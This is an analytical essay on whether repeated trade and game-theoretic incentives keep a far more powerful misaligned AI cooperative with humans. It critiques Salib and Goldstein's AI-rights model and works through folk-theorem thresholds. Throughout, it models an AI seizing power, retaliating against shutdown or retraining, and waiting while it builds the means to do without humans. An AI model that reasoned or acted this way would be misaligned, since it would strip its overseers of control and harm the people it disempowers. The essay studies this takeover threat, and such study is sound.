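# Whether repeated interaction keeps far more powerful AI cooperative with humans

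## The claim and the game theory behind it

AI companies are trying to build systems that can do most human work and pursue goals for long periods without supervision. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that such a system's goals match those of its builders, and researchers call a system "misaligned" when its goals do not match. A misaligned and very capable AI might take what it wanted from humans by force or fraud. One reply is that it would have little reason to, because it would do better by trading with them.

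The strongest form of the reply is that a party that expects to be around for a long time has to weigh a single large gain from theft against many years of smaller gains from trade. Fighting also destroys some of what the fighters want, and even a strong attacker can lose. This argument doesn't require the AI to like people or share their values. Assadi (2026) points out in *The case for AI property rights* that a "paperclip maximizer", an imagined AI that wants only as many paperclips as possible, could work, invest its wages and buy paperclips. It would revolt only if it expected to get more paperclips that way, after allowing for the risk.

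The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of the case in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), arguing that humans should want future robots to be law-abiding and should care much less about what the robots value. *Consider granting AIs freedom* (Barnett, 2024) argues that legal freedoms would give AIs a reason to avoid violent rebellion and theft. The law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to argue that AIs with rights to make contracts, hold property and sue could make many small trades with humans, worth more in total than an attack. Assadi argues that AIs who own property would leave human property alone for fear of being the next victims.

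Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this reasoning in *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They reply that AIs could respect one another's property while ignoring that of humans, who would lack the leverage to enforce their property rights. Mohseni (2026) also rejects it in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, arguing that once humans can neither withhold anything the AI needs nor do it much harm, only the AI's own care for them can keep them as well off as they were before.

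The optimists rely on different long-term relationships. In Salib and Goldstein's account, AI cooperates to keep humans as trading partners. Hanson and Assadi accept that humans may one day have nothing to sell, so they rely on the AIs' continuing need for law to keep the peace among themselves. The game theory is the same in both cases, but the players differ, and so does the party that must punish defection.

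### The prisoner's dilemma, once and repeated

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its usual starting point for studying cooperation is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose humans agree to give an AI computing power in exchange for the cure for a disease. Each side can honour the deal or cheat. The numbers show how good each result is for each side.

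| | AI honours the deal | AI cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Humans honour the deal | humans 3, AI 3 | humans 0, AI 5 |
| Humans cheat | humans 5, AI 0 | humans 1, AI 1 |

If humans honour the deal, the AI gets 5 by cheating and 3 by honouring it too. If humans cheat, the AI gets 1 by cheating and 0 by honouring the deal. The AI does better by cheating whatever humans do, and the same reasoning holds for humans. So both cheat and each gets 1, although each could have had 3 if both had honoured the deal. Mutual cheating is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain by changing only its own choice.

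Salib and Goldstein use the same payoffs, in thousands, for relations between humans and AIs under present law. But their two moves are "attack" and "ignore", and an attack aims to disempower the other side permanently. This matters when the game repeats, because a party that wins such an attack doesn't have to face the other side next month, the way it would after cheating on one shipment.

If the same two parties meet round after round, with no fixed end, and each remembers what the other did, cheating today can lower a player's payoffs in later rounds. How much those later losses matter to the player now depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a player puts on the next round relative to this one. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 is worth 2.7 now if it comes in the next round and 2.43 if it comes in the round after that. The discount factor reflects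 doubt about whether the dealings will continue as well as impatience. A player who does not mind waiting, but who sees a one in ten chance after each round that the dealings will end, also has a δ of 0.9. The political scientist Robert Axelrod, whose book *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984) brought these ideas to a wide public, used the phrase "shadow of the future" for the influence of expected later dealings on what a player does now.

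The simplest strategy that exploits this shadow is the grim trigger, which means honouring the deal until the other side cheats and then never again. Suppose that humans play it. An AI that always honours the deal gets 3 in every round, which is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

An AI that cheats gets 5 at once. After that humans always cheat, the AI's best reply is to cheat as well, and it gets 1 in every later round:

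5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ).

If the first sum is at least as large as the second, multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. With δ = 0.9, honouring the deal is worth 30 and cheating is worth 14. With δ = 0.3, honouring is worth about 4.3 and cheating about 5.4, so a player that impatient cheats.

A threshold of one half is not demanding. If a round lasts a year, a player with that discount factor would see no difference between one dollar now and two dollars in a year's time. Ordinary investors are far more patient than this, and software that does not age might be more patient still, which is part of the claim's appeal. But the threshold moves with the payoffs. In general the grim trigger needs

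δ ≥ gain / (gain + loss),

where the gain is what a cheater wins in the round of the cheating (here 5 − 3 = 2) and the loss is what it gives up in each later round (here 3 − 1 = 2). If the AI could seize 50 instead of 5, the gain would be 47 and the threshold about 0.96. If punishment cost the AI nothing, the threshold would be 1, and no amount of patience would be enough.

A threat also has to be believable, and the grim trigger's is, because once both sides expect cheating for ever, neither can gain by honouring deals on its own. *Supergames*, a section of an open economics textbook, gives this as the reason the strategy is credible. But the grim trigger is harsh, since one mistake ends cooperation for good. Tit for tat, which won Axelrod's computer tournaments, is more forgiving and cheats only in the round after the other side has cheated. This forgiveness makes cooperation harder to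 sustain. On this table tit for tat needs a δ of at least 2/3, because a cheater can take 5, accept 0 for one round and then return to 3s.

Repeated interaction sustains cooperation only if the players don't know when the game will end. If both know that round ten is the last, nobody can punish cheating in that round, so both cheat. Cheating in round nine then has no further consequence either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* treats this unravelling as one form of the "chainstore paradox". For an AI, any foreseeable date after which dealings with humans stop mattering would work much like a last round.

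The other condition is that a cheater cannot simply leave and start again with a stranger. The table treats "humans" and "the AI" as single players, but in practice an AI could deal with billions of people. *Beyond Symmetry in Repeated Games with Restarts* (Fleischmann, Fragkia and Berker, 2025) studies players who can leave at any time and whose new partners cannot check their history. In one of its examples, mutual cooperation gives each side 8 a round and the best cheat gives 17, so a cheater could move from partner to partner and collect 17 every time. To prevent this, every new relationship starts with a round worth 1 and then a round worth 2 before full cooperation begins. A player who cheats in the third round and starts over now averages (1 + 2 + 17) / 3, or about 6.7 a round, which is less than the long-run average of 8 from continuing to cooperate. Among humans, courts and reputations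 help deter people from cheating and moving on, which is one reason so many of the optimists write about law.

### What the folk theorem establishes

Cooperation under the grim trigger is one example of a much more general result, which needs two further ideas. A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can. The AI's best reply gets it 5 if humans honour deals and 1 if they cheat, so its minmax payoff is 1. By the same reasoning, the minmax payoff for humans is also 1. An individually rational payoff is one at least as high as the player's minmax payoff. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could then do better by switching to its best reply.

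According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible payoffs above everyone's minmax payoff. Payoffs are feasible if some pattern of play produces them on average over many rounds. The theorem got its name because game theorists knew a version of it before anyone published it. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) gave an important early proof, in which players punish a cheater by going back to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. This supports any outcome that everyone prefers to that equilibrium. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) extended the range down to the minmax payoffs, which in many games are lower than the one-shot equilibrium payoffs. It also partly addressed the problem of the last round by showing that, in a long game with a known end, a small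 doubt about what the other player wants can be enough to support approximately the same payoffs.

The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but Rasmusen (1992) summarises it more broadly, as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has "many different equilibrium outcomes". With the payoffs in the table above, both sides could honour the deal in odd rounds, while in even rounds the AI cheats and humans still honour it. The AI then averages 4 a round and humans average 1.5. If any departure from this pattern leads both sides to cheat for ever, humans will keep to it provided their δ is above about 0.84, since 1.5 a round is better than 1. Cheating in every round is also an equilibrium, at any discount factor. Fair cooperation is therefore only one of the stable results that repetition allows, and something else (bargaining, custom, law) has to settle which one the players reach.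 The two minmax payoffs are equal here only because the table gives each side the same power to hurt the other.

### What "far more powerful" means

Salib and Goldstein sort AI systems by how a conflict with humanity would go. Humans can reliably control low-power AI, however much its interests conflict with theirs. Writing in 2026, Salib and Goldstein put the systems of the day in this class because people could turn them off. High-power AI could reliably overpower humanity if it chose to, and might need nothing from humans and face no risk in attacking them. Moderate-power AI, between the two, has some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would expose it to real risks.

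These definitions do not measure intelligence. Salib and Goldstein describe moderate-power systems as roughly human-level, but allow for wide variation above and below. They argue that even a superintelligent AI could stay in the moderate class for a long time if it still stood to lose a lot from fighting and still found human work useful. By the same logic, a less intelligent system that controlled the right weapons could count as high-power. Better human defences would also move the boundary between the classes.

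The claim about repeated dealings is strongest for moderate-power AI, where both sides can hurt each other and the table above is at least roughly accurate. "Far more powerful" here means the upper end of that class and everything beyond it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their argument does not hold at every level of AI power, writing that "at the limit of AI power, no human-AI cooperation is possible." The dispute is over how far away that limit is, and whether anything else protects humans from an AI that reaches it.

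### Three outcomes that "cooperative" can hide

A writer who predicts that AI will remain cooperative may mean that it will not kill humans, that it will let them keep their property, or that humans will be better off than before advanced AI existed. These claims are easy to confuse, but one can be true while another is false. An AI could leave everyone alive and take everything they own. It could also respect property rights while wages fell and other AIs outbid people for land and energy, so that human savings bought less than they used to. An AI that cared about human welfare for its own sake might expropriate humans and then provide for them lavishly. That would be a good outcome by some standards, but it would result from the AI's care for humans rather than the prospect of gain from trade.

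The optimists focus on different outcomes. Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with catastrophic violence; they think trade could make humans immensely wealthy but say this is not guaranteed. Hanson and Assadi argue that property would be secure. Hanson also suggests that property would be enough, because in a vastly richer world even a modest "retirement income" should buy humans a comfortable place. This depends on humans owning enough at the start, and on prices.

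Mohseni uses the most demanding standard, the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before advanced AI existed. The disagreement point, which is what each side gets if bargaining fails, can be much lower, because a strong AI may be able to take away things humans had before it arrived. Suppose life before AI was worth 2 a round to humans. The lopsided pattern of play described earlier gives them 1.5, and a breakdown would give them 1. Humans are right to accept 1.5, and the peace is stable because nobody has a reason to start a fight, but humans would have been better off if the AI had never existed.

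## What the folk theorem allows when one side cannot punish

In the examples so far, each side could respond to cheating by cheating back, which limited the other to a payoff of 1 per round. Now suppose that humans gradually lose the ability to retaliate while the AI keeps its own. A single deal can show the effect.

Humans and an AI together produce 10 a round. Under the deal the AI gets E of this and humans get the rest. The AI can instead take everything in one round, which pays it S. From the next round on, humans treat it as badly as they can, and this leaves it P a round. The grim-trigger threshold, gain / (gain + loss), applies here too. The AI gains S − E in the round when it cheats and loses E − P in each later round, so it keeps the deal if

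δ ≥ (S − E) / (S − P).

*Playing Against the Machine* (2026), an experiment in which people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with an AI, relies on the same formula. Each player gets 30 when both cooperate, 37 for cheating a cooperator and 17 when both cheat, so the threshold is 7/20, or 0.35. The chance of another round is 80%, well above that. If mutual cheating had given each player 29 instead of 17, the threshold would have been 7/8, or 0.875, and 80% would have been too low.

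Now let S be 10 and E be 4, so that the AI gets 4 a round under the deal and humans get 6.

| What humans' worst treatment leaves the AI (P) | Lowest δ at which the AI keeps the deal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.86 |
| 3.9 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1 |
| 5 | none |

Only the punishment differs between the rows, while the temptation and the value of the deal stay the same. When P is 0, the AI keeps the deal even if it sees a 40% chance that the dealings will end after each round. When P is 3.9, a 2% chance is enough to make it cheat. Once P reaches 4, cheating loses the AI nothing in later rounds, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to make it keep the deal.

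Slow detection raises the threshold further. If the AI can take 10 a round for five rounds before humans notice, the required δ is the fifth root of the figure in the table, which is 0.90 when P is 0 and 0.97 when P is 3. *Test-then-Punish* (Capitaine, Scheid and colleagues, 2026) studies players who can never be certain that a partner has cheated, because the agreed behaviour is partly random. They keep testing the partner's record statistically and switch to permanent punishment once the evidence is strong enough. With enough patience, this supports the usual range of payoffs. One version of the test limits the risk of punishing an innocent partner over the whole game but deters only cheating that follows a constant pattern, while the other deters every kind of cheating without that limit.

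People would also have to learn about an AI's cheating from one another before they could punish it together. *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games* (Benso, 2025) studies players who can see and talk to only their neighbours in a network. The folk theorem holds in these games if and only if the network stays connected when any one player is removed. An AI that carried most of the messages between people could break this condition, since it could stop news of its own cheating from spreading.

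### The floor under the AI

Humans cannot make P as low as they like, because they can never hold the AI below its minmax payoff, v. Fudenberg and Maskin also call this payoff a player's "reservation value".

The value of v depends on what humans control. If they can cut the AI's electricity, seize its chips or shut it down, v may be close to 0. If the AI runs its own power stations and can defend them, v is roughly what it can produce and hold by itself, including anything it has taken from humans. Humans who have lost every other sanction can still refuse to trade, and other AIs might punish on their behalf, but either would help only by lowering v. Since P is at least v, each means of punishment that humans lose can raise the lowest possible P and move the deal further down the table.

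Humans may also not be willing to carry out a punishment that they could still inflict. Punishing usually hurts the punisher too, and Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which it hurts the punisher more than the victim. In their proof for two players, both sides punish for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the deal, and the count restarts if either side fails to do its part. The punisher has a reason to go through with it because the deal then resumes, so the incentive is weaker for a party whose share of the deal is small. Suppose that punishing leaves humans with −2 a round, that they could secure 0 by giving up, and that δ is 0.9. Punishing is then better for them than giving up for at most 13 rounds if the deal is worth 6 a round to them, and for at most three if it is worth 1.

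### How the range of outcomes moves

The rise in v also lowers the most that humans can get. No equilibrium gives the AI less than v, and the two sides have only 10 to share, so humans can get at most 10 − v. That limit is 10 when v is 0, 7 when v is 3, 1 when v is 9, and 0 when v is 10.

The shift in power also lowers the payoff that humans can guarantee themselves. Suppose humans could at first get 3 a round without the AI's help. This guaranteed them at least 3 in any equilibrium and limited the AI to at most 7. If the AI can later shut them out of land, energy and markets, it can keep their payoff near 0, and they can no longer count on getting 3 by refusing a worse deal. The table shows both changes.

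| AI's floor (v) | Humans' floor | Range for the AI | Range for humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 to 7 | 3 to 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 to 10 | 0 to 7 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 to 10 | 0 to 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The folk theorem holds in every row. Sufficiently patient players can still sustain any feasible payoffs above both floors. But further down the table, these payoffs get closer to the AI getting everything, and in the last row none remain, because the AI would have to get more than 10 and there is only 10 to divide.

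Cooperation need not break down along the way. When v is 9, the AI will not keep a deal that gives it 4, however patient it is. It will keep one that gives it 9.5, and the threshold for that deal is (10 − 9.5) / (10 − 9), or 0.5, which is lower than the 0.6 needed for the original deal when humans could punish the AI down to 0. Trade would remain steady and peaceful, but humans would receive 0.5 a round instead of 6. Repeated dealings could therefore keep a powerful AI peaceful without protecting human living standards.

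Optimists can fairly reply that total output need not stay at 10. If advanced AI raised it to 1,000 a round and could produce 990 of that alone, humans could get up to 10, as much as they and the AI together produced before. Humans can get at most what they add to output, which could be a comfortable living even if it were a tiny share of the total. But the theorem also allows them to get almost nothing in that richer world, and it gives no reason to expect one result over the other.

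*Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves a folk theorem for language models that advise many people in a repeated game. It also requires that each model get at least its minmax payoff. In one example, three models can all be stuck at a payoff of 0, although any of them could get 1 in a single round by changing its advice to some of its clients. The prospect of retaliation by the other two deters each from doing so. Repetition can therefore sustain an outcome that is bad for everybody, and a strong player can use the same kind of threat to hold a weak one to poor terms.

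### Why patience does not help

An AI might be far more patient than any human, but the usual claim that patience favours cooperation in repeated games holds only while the AI has something to lose in later rounds. In the last row of the first table, P is 5 and the deal gives the AI 4 per round. With a δ of 0.9, keeping the deal is worth 40 and breaking it is worth 55. With a δ of 0.99, the figures are 400 and 505. The advantage of breaking the deal grows from 15 to 105 because a more patient AI puts more weight on the later rounds, in which it is better off without the deal.

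Several economists have found the same reversal in models of war. In *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (Skaperdas and Syropoulos 1996), conflict wastes more when the parties value the future more and when their resources could grow faster. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2000) explain in *Conflict without Misperceptions or Incomplete Information* that the rewards of war compound because winning today can make a party stronger tomorrow.

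McBride and Skaperdas (2014), in *Conflict, settlement, and the shadow of the future*, give the clearest version. Two sides contest a prize in every round, and both have to keep paying for arms as long as peace lasts. A fight destroys part of the prize once. The loser then drops out for good, and the winner collects the whole prize in every later round without paying for arms. Trigger strategies cannot keep the peace here because a loser who has gone cannot punish anyone. Fighting is the equilibrium whenever δ is above

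D / (A + D),

where D is the value destroyed in the fight and A is what the two sides together spend on arms each round.

McBride and Skaperdas tested this on 72 students in Los Angeles. The prize was 100 points, each side paid 30 for arms, and a fight destroyed 30, so the threshold was 30/90, or one third. If both students chose to split the prize, each earned 20 a round. If either chose to fight, a random draw picked the winner. With no chance of a second round, splitting was worth 20 to each student and fighting was worth 5 on average, and students chose to fight 27% of the time. With a 50% chance of another round after each one, splitting was worth 40 and fighting 55, and they chose to fight 63% of the time. With a 75% chance, splitting was worth 80 and fighting 155, and they chose to fight 66% of the time.

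These students were equally strong. The case of a dominant AI differs in a way that partly favours the optimists. In this model, the winner of a fight saves mainly by no longer spending money on arms. An AI with little to fear from humans would spend little on guarding against them, so it would save little by getting rid of them. If the two sides' combined spending on arms falls from 60 to 3, the threshold for fighting rises from 0.33 to 0.91. The weaker side doesn't gain much from this peace, though. If it has a 1% chance of winning and no arms of its own, the smallest payment that stops it from fighting is about 1 of the 100 points each round when δ is 0.9, which puts this peace in the same corner as before.

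### When a takeover ends the game

All of these thresholds except the last are based on the assumption that both parties face the same choices again after the AI cheats. This is reasonable if the AI has withheld one shipment, but it makes little sense if the AI has seized the power grid and the armed forces, because humans then have no next round in which to respond.

Game theorists model such cases as stochastic games, in which the payoffs in each round depend on a "state" that the players' actions can change. The state might be a stock of capital, a technology or the balance of military power. A state is absorbing if players who enter it can never leave. Fudenberg and Yamamoto (2009) point out in *The Folk Theorem for Irreducible Stochastic Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* that, when a game has absorbing states, a single deviation can permanently change both which payoffs are feasible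 and what each player can secure. They add that any one-shot game can be written as the first round of a stochastic game with an absorbing second state. Much of the reasoning about last rounds therefore applies even if the game has no final round.

Dutta (1995), in *A Folk Theorem for Stochastic Games*, showed that the folk theorem nevertheless extends to a wide range of these games. Marlats (2015), in *A Folk theorem for stochastic games with finite horizon*, sets out the three conditions that Dutta's result needs:

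- The same long-run average payoffs are feasible from every state.
- Each player's long-run minmax payoff is the same from every state.
- The feasible payoffs vary in as many dimensions as there are players, which leaves room to reward or punish each player separately.

The first two conditions keep punishment available. If a player could move the game to a state where its floor was higher or where the others had fewer options, it could escape punishment. When the range of payoffs is the same from every starting point, players can reward or punish each other "in a flexible way", as Yamamoto (2019) puts it in *Stochastic games with hidden states*. Fudenberg and Yamamoto give a simple test: both conditions hold if no single player can stop the game from returning to any of its states. An irreversible takeover fails this test because it stops the game from returning to earlier states.

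Adding a second state to the running example shows which of the three conditions fail. While the balance of power lasts, the deal gives the AI 4 and humans 6. If the AI takes over, the game moves permanently to a state in which the AI gets 9 a round and humans get 0. The first condition fails because the division into 4 and 6 is no longer feasible after the takeover. The third also fails then, because only one division is left.

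The second condition depends on how easily the AI can take over. Suppose that an attempt succeeds half the time and that failure leaves the AI with nothing. A very patient AI can guarantee itself an average of about 4.5 while the balance lasts and 9 after a successful takeover, so its floor differs between the two states and the condition fails. If humans can do nothing to prevent a takeover, the AI's long-run floor is already about 9 during the balance, because it could take over tomorrow, and the humans' floor is already 0 for the same reason. The second condition then holds, but only because humans have lost their leverage even before a takeover.

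Some takeovers might leave the AI able to hand power back if it chose to. If humans cannot stop such an AI, all three conditions can hold and Dutta's theorem applies again, with a floor of 9 for the AI and 0 for humans. Under the theorem, humans can get at most 1 a round. Reversibility protects them only if they can reverse the takeover themselves.

A takeover won't necessarily happen just because it is possible. When the theorem's conditions fail, it no longer guarantees that patient players can sustain a given deal, but the deal may still be stable for other reasons. For example, suppose the AI could make only 2 a round after taking over, because human workers and institutions had been producing most of the output. Replacing P with 2 in the threshold formula gives 6/8, so an AI with a δ above 0.75 would keep the deal.

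A change of state can even serve as the punishment. Marlats gives an example in which every state is a prisoner's dilemma and both players know when the game will end. If the state never changed, they would cheat in every round. But cheating in the best state sends both players through a state where mutual cheating gives each of them a payoff of -2, and then into one where it gives them 1 a round instead of 2. This is enough to sustain cooperation in all but the last few rounds of a long game. Humans would be in a similar position if a war with them did lasting damage to things the AI needed. But Marlats also points out that a player may accept losses now to reach a state with higher payoffs, even if the others punish it on the way. An AI could likewise put up with poor terms or sanctions for years while it built the factories that would let it do without humans.

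Dutta's theorem also concerns players whose patience approaches the limit of δ = 1. As *Equilibrium Payoffs in Stochastic Games with Gradual State Changes* explains, the time spent waiting for the state to change then counts for almost nothing. *A folk theorem for stochastic games with infrequent state changes* (Pęski and Wiseman, 2015) proves a different folk theorem for games in which this waiting time still matters. The difference is important for people. If humans lost their property and recovered it after 50 years, the loss would be reversible in Dutta's sense, but for a person with a yearly δ of 0.97, those 50 years carry 78% of the weight of the entire future.

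When a takeover would be permanent but might fail, the AI's decision depends much more on its chance of success than on its patience. Suppose that success is worth 10 to the AI in the first round and 9 in every later one, and that failure leaves it with nothing from then on. If its chance of success is below 40%, it keeps a deal worth 4 a round however impatient it is. If the chance is above about 44%, it breaks the deal however patient it is. Its patience matters only between those two thresholds. This calculation assumes that the AI must try now or never. An AI that expected its chances to improve could keep the deal for now and try later, and until then it would behave just like an AI that never meant to try.

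## Salib and Goldstein's model of repeated trade between humans and AI

Salib and Goldstein believe theirs is the first formal game-theoretic model of competition between humans and AIs that can do most human work. The model treats each side as a single player and begins with a game the two play only once. Salib and Goldstein call this game the state of nature because current law gives AIs neither rights nor duties.

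| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores humans | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

In this model, humans "attack" an AI if they do anything that stops it from pursuing its goals, including switching it off or retraining it. A company that owns a misaligned AI has good reason to do this, since every hour the AI spends on its own goals is an hour lost to the company, and the law will support the company. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, but the AI may retaliate against anyone it expects to side with the company. The AI has a matching reason to disable humans. A limited attack is dangerous for either side, since an AI that killed only the executive trying to switch it off, for example, would then have to face everyone else.

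This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each. Threatening the AI with penalties doesn't help, because an AI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose.

A promise by humans not to delete an AI helps only for some payoffs. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a promise changes the humans' hostile move from destruction to exploitation, which gives humans 3,500 and an obedient AI 1,500. The AI prefers this to the 1,000 it would get from war, and humans prefer it to the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, there would be only 3,999 to share, and no division could give the AI more than 1,000 and humans more than 3,000. Humans might also withdraw the protection later, and the AI would have reason to expect this because humans lose whatever the AI gains from it.

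### From one peace treaty to many small trades

Nobody could enforce a contract in which humans and AI agreed not to attack each other. If the AI broke it by disempowering humanity, no working court would be left, and possibly nobody to bring a suit. In an episode of the AXRP podcast, *44 - Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety* (Filan, 2025), Salib asks who would hear the case if all the judges were dead.

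Courts can enforce a sale, however. Without a court, a buyer and a seller face the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. A court can make whoever cheats pay the agreed price and the costs of the lawsuit. In Salib and Goldstein's numbers, a broken contract then leaves each side with 2, and an honoured one with 3. Honouring the contract becomes the better choice whatever the other side does.

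Humans could therefore trade computing power to an AI for a vaccine, and then trade again. If either side cheated, the other could take it to court. Present law makes such deals almost impossible, because the AI's customers can refuse to pay and its owner can take whatever it earns. The rights Salib and Goldstein propose would remove these obstacles.

The full model combines the two games. In every round, each side can trade or attack. Trade gives each side 3 and leads to another round, while an attack brings the payoffs in the first table and ends the game. After 1,667 rounds of trade, each side has gained 5,001, more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Salib and Goldstein conclude that both sides would do better to keep trading.

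In the model, courts punish cheating on a sale, but the only penalty for an attack is the loss of future trade. Contract rights help keep the peace because they make that future trade worth having.

Daniel Filan, the podcast's host, asked whether reputation could sustain trade without courts, since most customers never sue. Salib agreed that reputation matters a great deal in an ordinary economy, but he argued that it builds on law. It works best in small communities where the same people keep dealing with each other. Someone in Houston who pays a stranger $6,000 for a home battery also relies on being able to sue if it never arrives. An AI without rights is worse off than any human merchant, because its owner can empty its account and the money legally belongs to the owner.

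### Testing the 1,667 rounds

Salib told Filan that the model is very simple, with two players and no discount rate, and that neither feature will hold in the real world. In a note to the article, Salib and Goldstein say that discounting would in general only increase the number of rounds needed. This is true if the AI is patient enough. With a δ of 0.9995, trade passes 5,000 after 3,583 rounds. But with a δ of 0.999, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000, so no number of rounds is enough. Trade beats attack only if

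3 / (1 − δ) > 5,000, or δ > 0.9994.

For an AI that does not mind waiting, this means the chance of trade ending after any given round must be below about 1 in 1,667.

How hard the threshold is to meet depends on the length of a round. In the interview, Salib imagines the two sides waking up every day and deciding whether to trade or fight. If a round is a day, the threshold corresponds to a yearly δ of about 0.80, which most investors would meet. If a round is a month, the yearly figure is 0.993. Shorter rounds make the threshold easier to meet only because they put more trade into each year. With daily rounds, the AI gains 1,095 a year from trading with humans, more than a fifth of what it would get by seizing everything that survived a war.

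A more serious problem is that the 5,000 is a lump sum. Salib and Goldstein say that a successful attacker gains control of everything that survives the conflict, and an AI in that position would presumably go on using it. Suppose that it also earns w in every round after the attack. Trade is then better only if

3 > 5,000(1 − δ) + δw.

This is the threshold formula from the previous section, with 5,000 as the value of cheating, 3 as the value of the deal and w as what the AI gets afterwards.

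| What the AI earns per round after winning (w) | Trade is better if δ is above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9994 |
| 1 | 0.9996 |
| 2 | 0.9998 |
| 2.9 | 0.99998 |
| 3 or more | never |

Here, w is the amount per round that the AI could get from humans' land, power stations and chips if it owned them. It excludes what the AI makes with its own resources, because the AI would make that both in peace and after victory. The relevant comparison is therefore between w and the 3 per round that the AI gains by trading with humans. Counting rounds can't show which is larger, because the model lets the value of trade grow forever while fixing the value of victory at 5,000.

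Even if the 5,000 already includes everything the AI would ever gain from its victory, as Salib and Goldstein could argue, that figure would also have to rise with the AI's patience, because a stream of w a round is worth w / (1 − δ). The comparison would again be between 3 and w. Their point about growth has the same problem. They note that after enough trade the two sides hold more than 10,000 between them, compared with at most 6,000 in the state of nature. Yet an attack still pays 5,000, as if nobody could seize the new wealth.

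Unusually, the model also erases past gains when either side attacks. Each side's total payoff becomes the figure in the table, so an AI that attacks after 1,000 rounds of trade ends up with 5,000, instead of the 8,000 it would have if it kept its earlier gains. This doesn't affect the thresholds above, but it matters a lot in the three-round game in the article's appendix. There, a one-sided attack gives the attacker 10, a mutual attack gives each side 2, and each round of trade gives each side 4. Three rounds of trade yield 12, so both sides trade to the end. If attackers kept what they had already earned, an AI that attacked in the third round would finish with 18. Humans would foresee this, and reasoning backward from the last round would lead both sides to attack in the first.

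Outside the appendix, Salib and Goldstein assume that the number of rounds is not fixed. Salib told Filan that one should be "medium worried" about a foreseeable end to trade, because it would lead both sides to start the war now. He hoped humans and AIs would use the early years of trade to agree on rules that made the later years safer, such as a limit on the speed of AI progress. A far more capable AI would probably be better than humans at working out when it would stop needing them.

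### Mutual attack remains possible

If all these conditions hold and peaceful trade is worth V to each side, with V above 5,000, the game looks like this.

| | Humans trade | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AI trades | AI V, humans V | AI 0, humans 5,000 |
| AI attacks | AI 5,000, humans 0 | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 |

Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each will join the hunt if he expects the other to, and will otherwise settle for a hare. Similarly, each side does best to trade if the other trades, but still does best to attack if the other attacks. Contract rights therefore add a peaceful equilibrium without removing the violent one. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) also finds one peaceful equilibrium and one in which each side attacks the other. In its model, an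 AI with more to lose than to gain from a confrontation will cooperate if humans trust it, but expecting a human attack could make confrontation more attractive.

Trading is better for the AI when it thinks the probability that humans will trade is above 1,000 / (V − 4,000). When V is 5,001, just after the 1,667th round, the AI has to be 99.9% sure that humans will trade. When V is 6,000 it has to be 50% sure, and when V is 10,000 only 17%.

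Salib and Goldstein argue that the gains from long-run trade are so large that two standard tests for selecting an equilibrium lead to trade. The first test selects the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which is trade once V exceeds 5,000. The second, risk dominance, selects the safer choice for players who are unsure what the other will do. With these payoffs, that choice is trade only when V exceeds 6,000, which requires more than 2,000 rounds, or a δ above 0.9995.

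The law can help here even if it changes nobody's payoffs, because each side can use it to predict what the other will do. Humans could make a weak AI work for them and keep everything it produced. If they give it rights instead, they give up that profit, so the AI has some reason to believe that they intend to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant AIs rights as soon as AIs can make good use of them, well before AIs become dangerous.

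This signal can reassure an AI about humans, but humans can't rely on it in return, because an AI that planned to attack once it was stronger would also be willing to sign contracts in the meantime. The signal also matters less as the AI gets stronger. A stag hunt is dangerous because each side fears the other, and an AI that humans could no longer hurt would have no reason to fear them. Its choice would depend only on whether it gained more from trading with humans or from taking what they had.

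Early rights would also give AIs something to lose. Salib told Filan that, without rights, the basic punishment for an AI is to turn it off, whereas a court can fine an AI that owns money. Salib and Goldstein would use such penalties to enforce duties, including bans on buying weapons and on improving their own abilities without human oversight. They would also deny AIs the right to copy themselves freely. The penalties could add a good deal to human leverage over moderately powerful AI. But a fine works only if someone can collect it, and an AI's wealth could help it become strong enough to ignore the court.

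### What the cost of war leaves to bargain over

Besides the gain from trade, the other reason for peace in Salib and Goldstein's account is that war is wasteful. In their example, a war would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side would have an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40% from fighting, so any peaceful division that gives both sides more than 40% is better for both. The 20% that war would have destroyed is called the bargaining range.

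The example changes as the AI becomes stronger. In the table below, all the resources together count as 100.

| AI's chance of winning | Destroyed by war | AI expects from war | Humans expect from war | What humans could get in peace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 to 60 |
| 90% | 20 | 72 | 8 | 8 to 28 |
| 99% | 20 | 79.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 to 20.8 |
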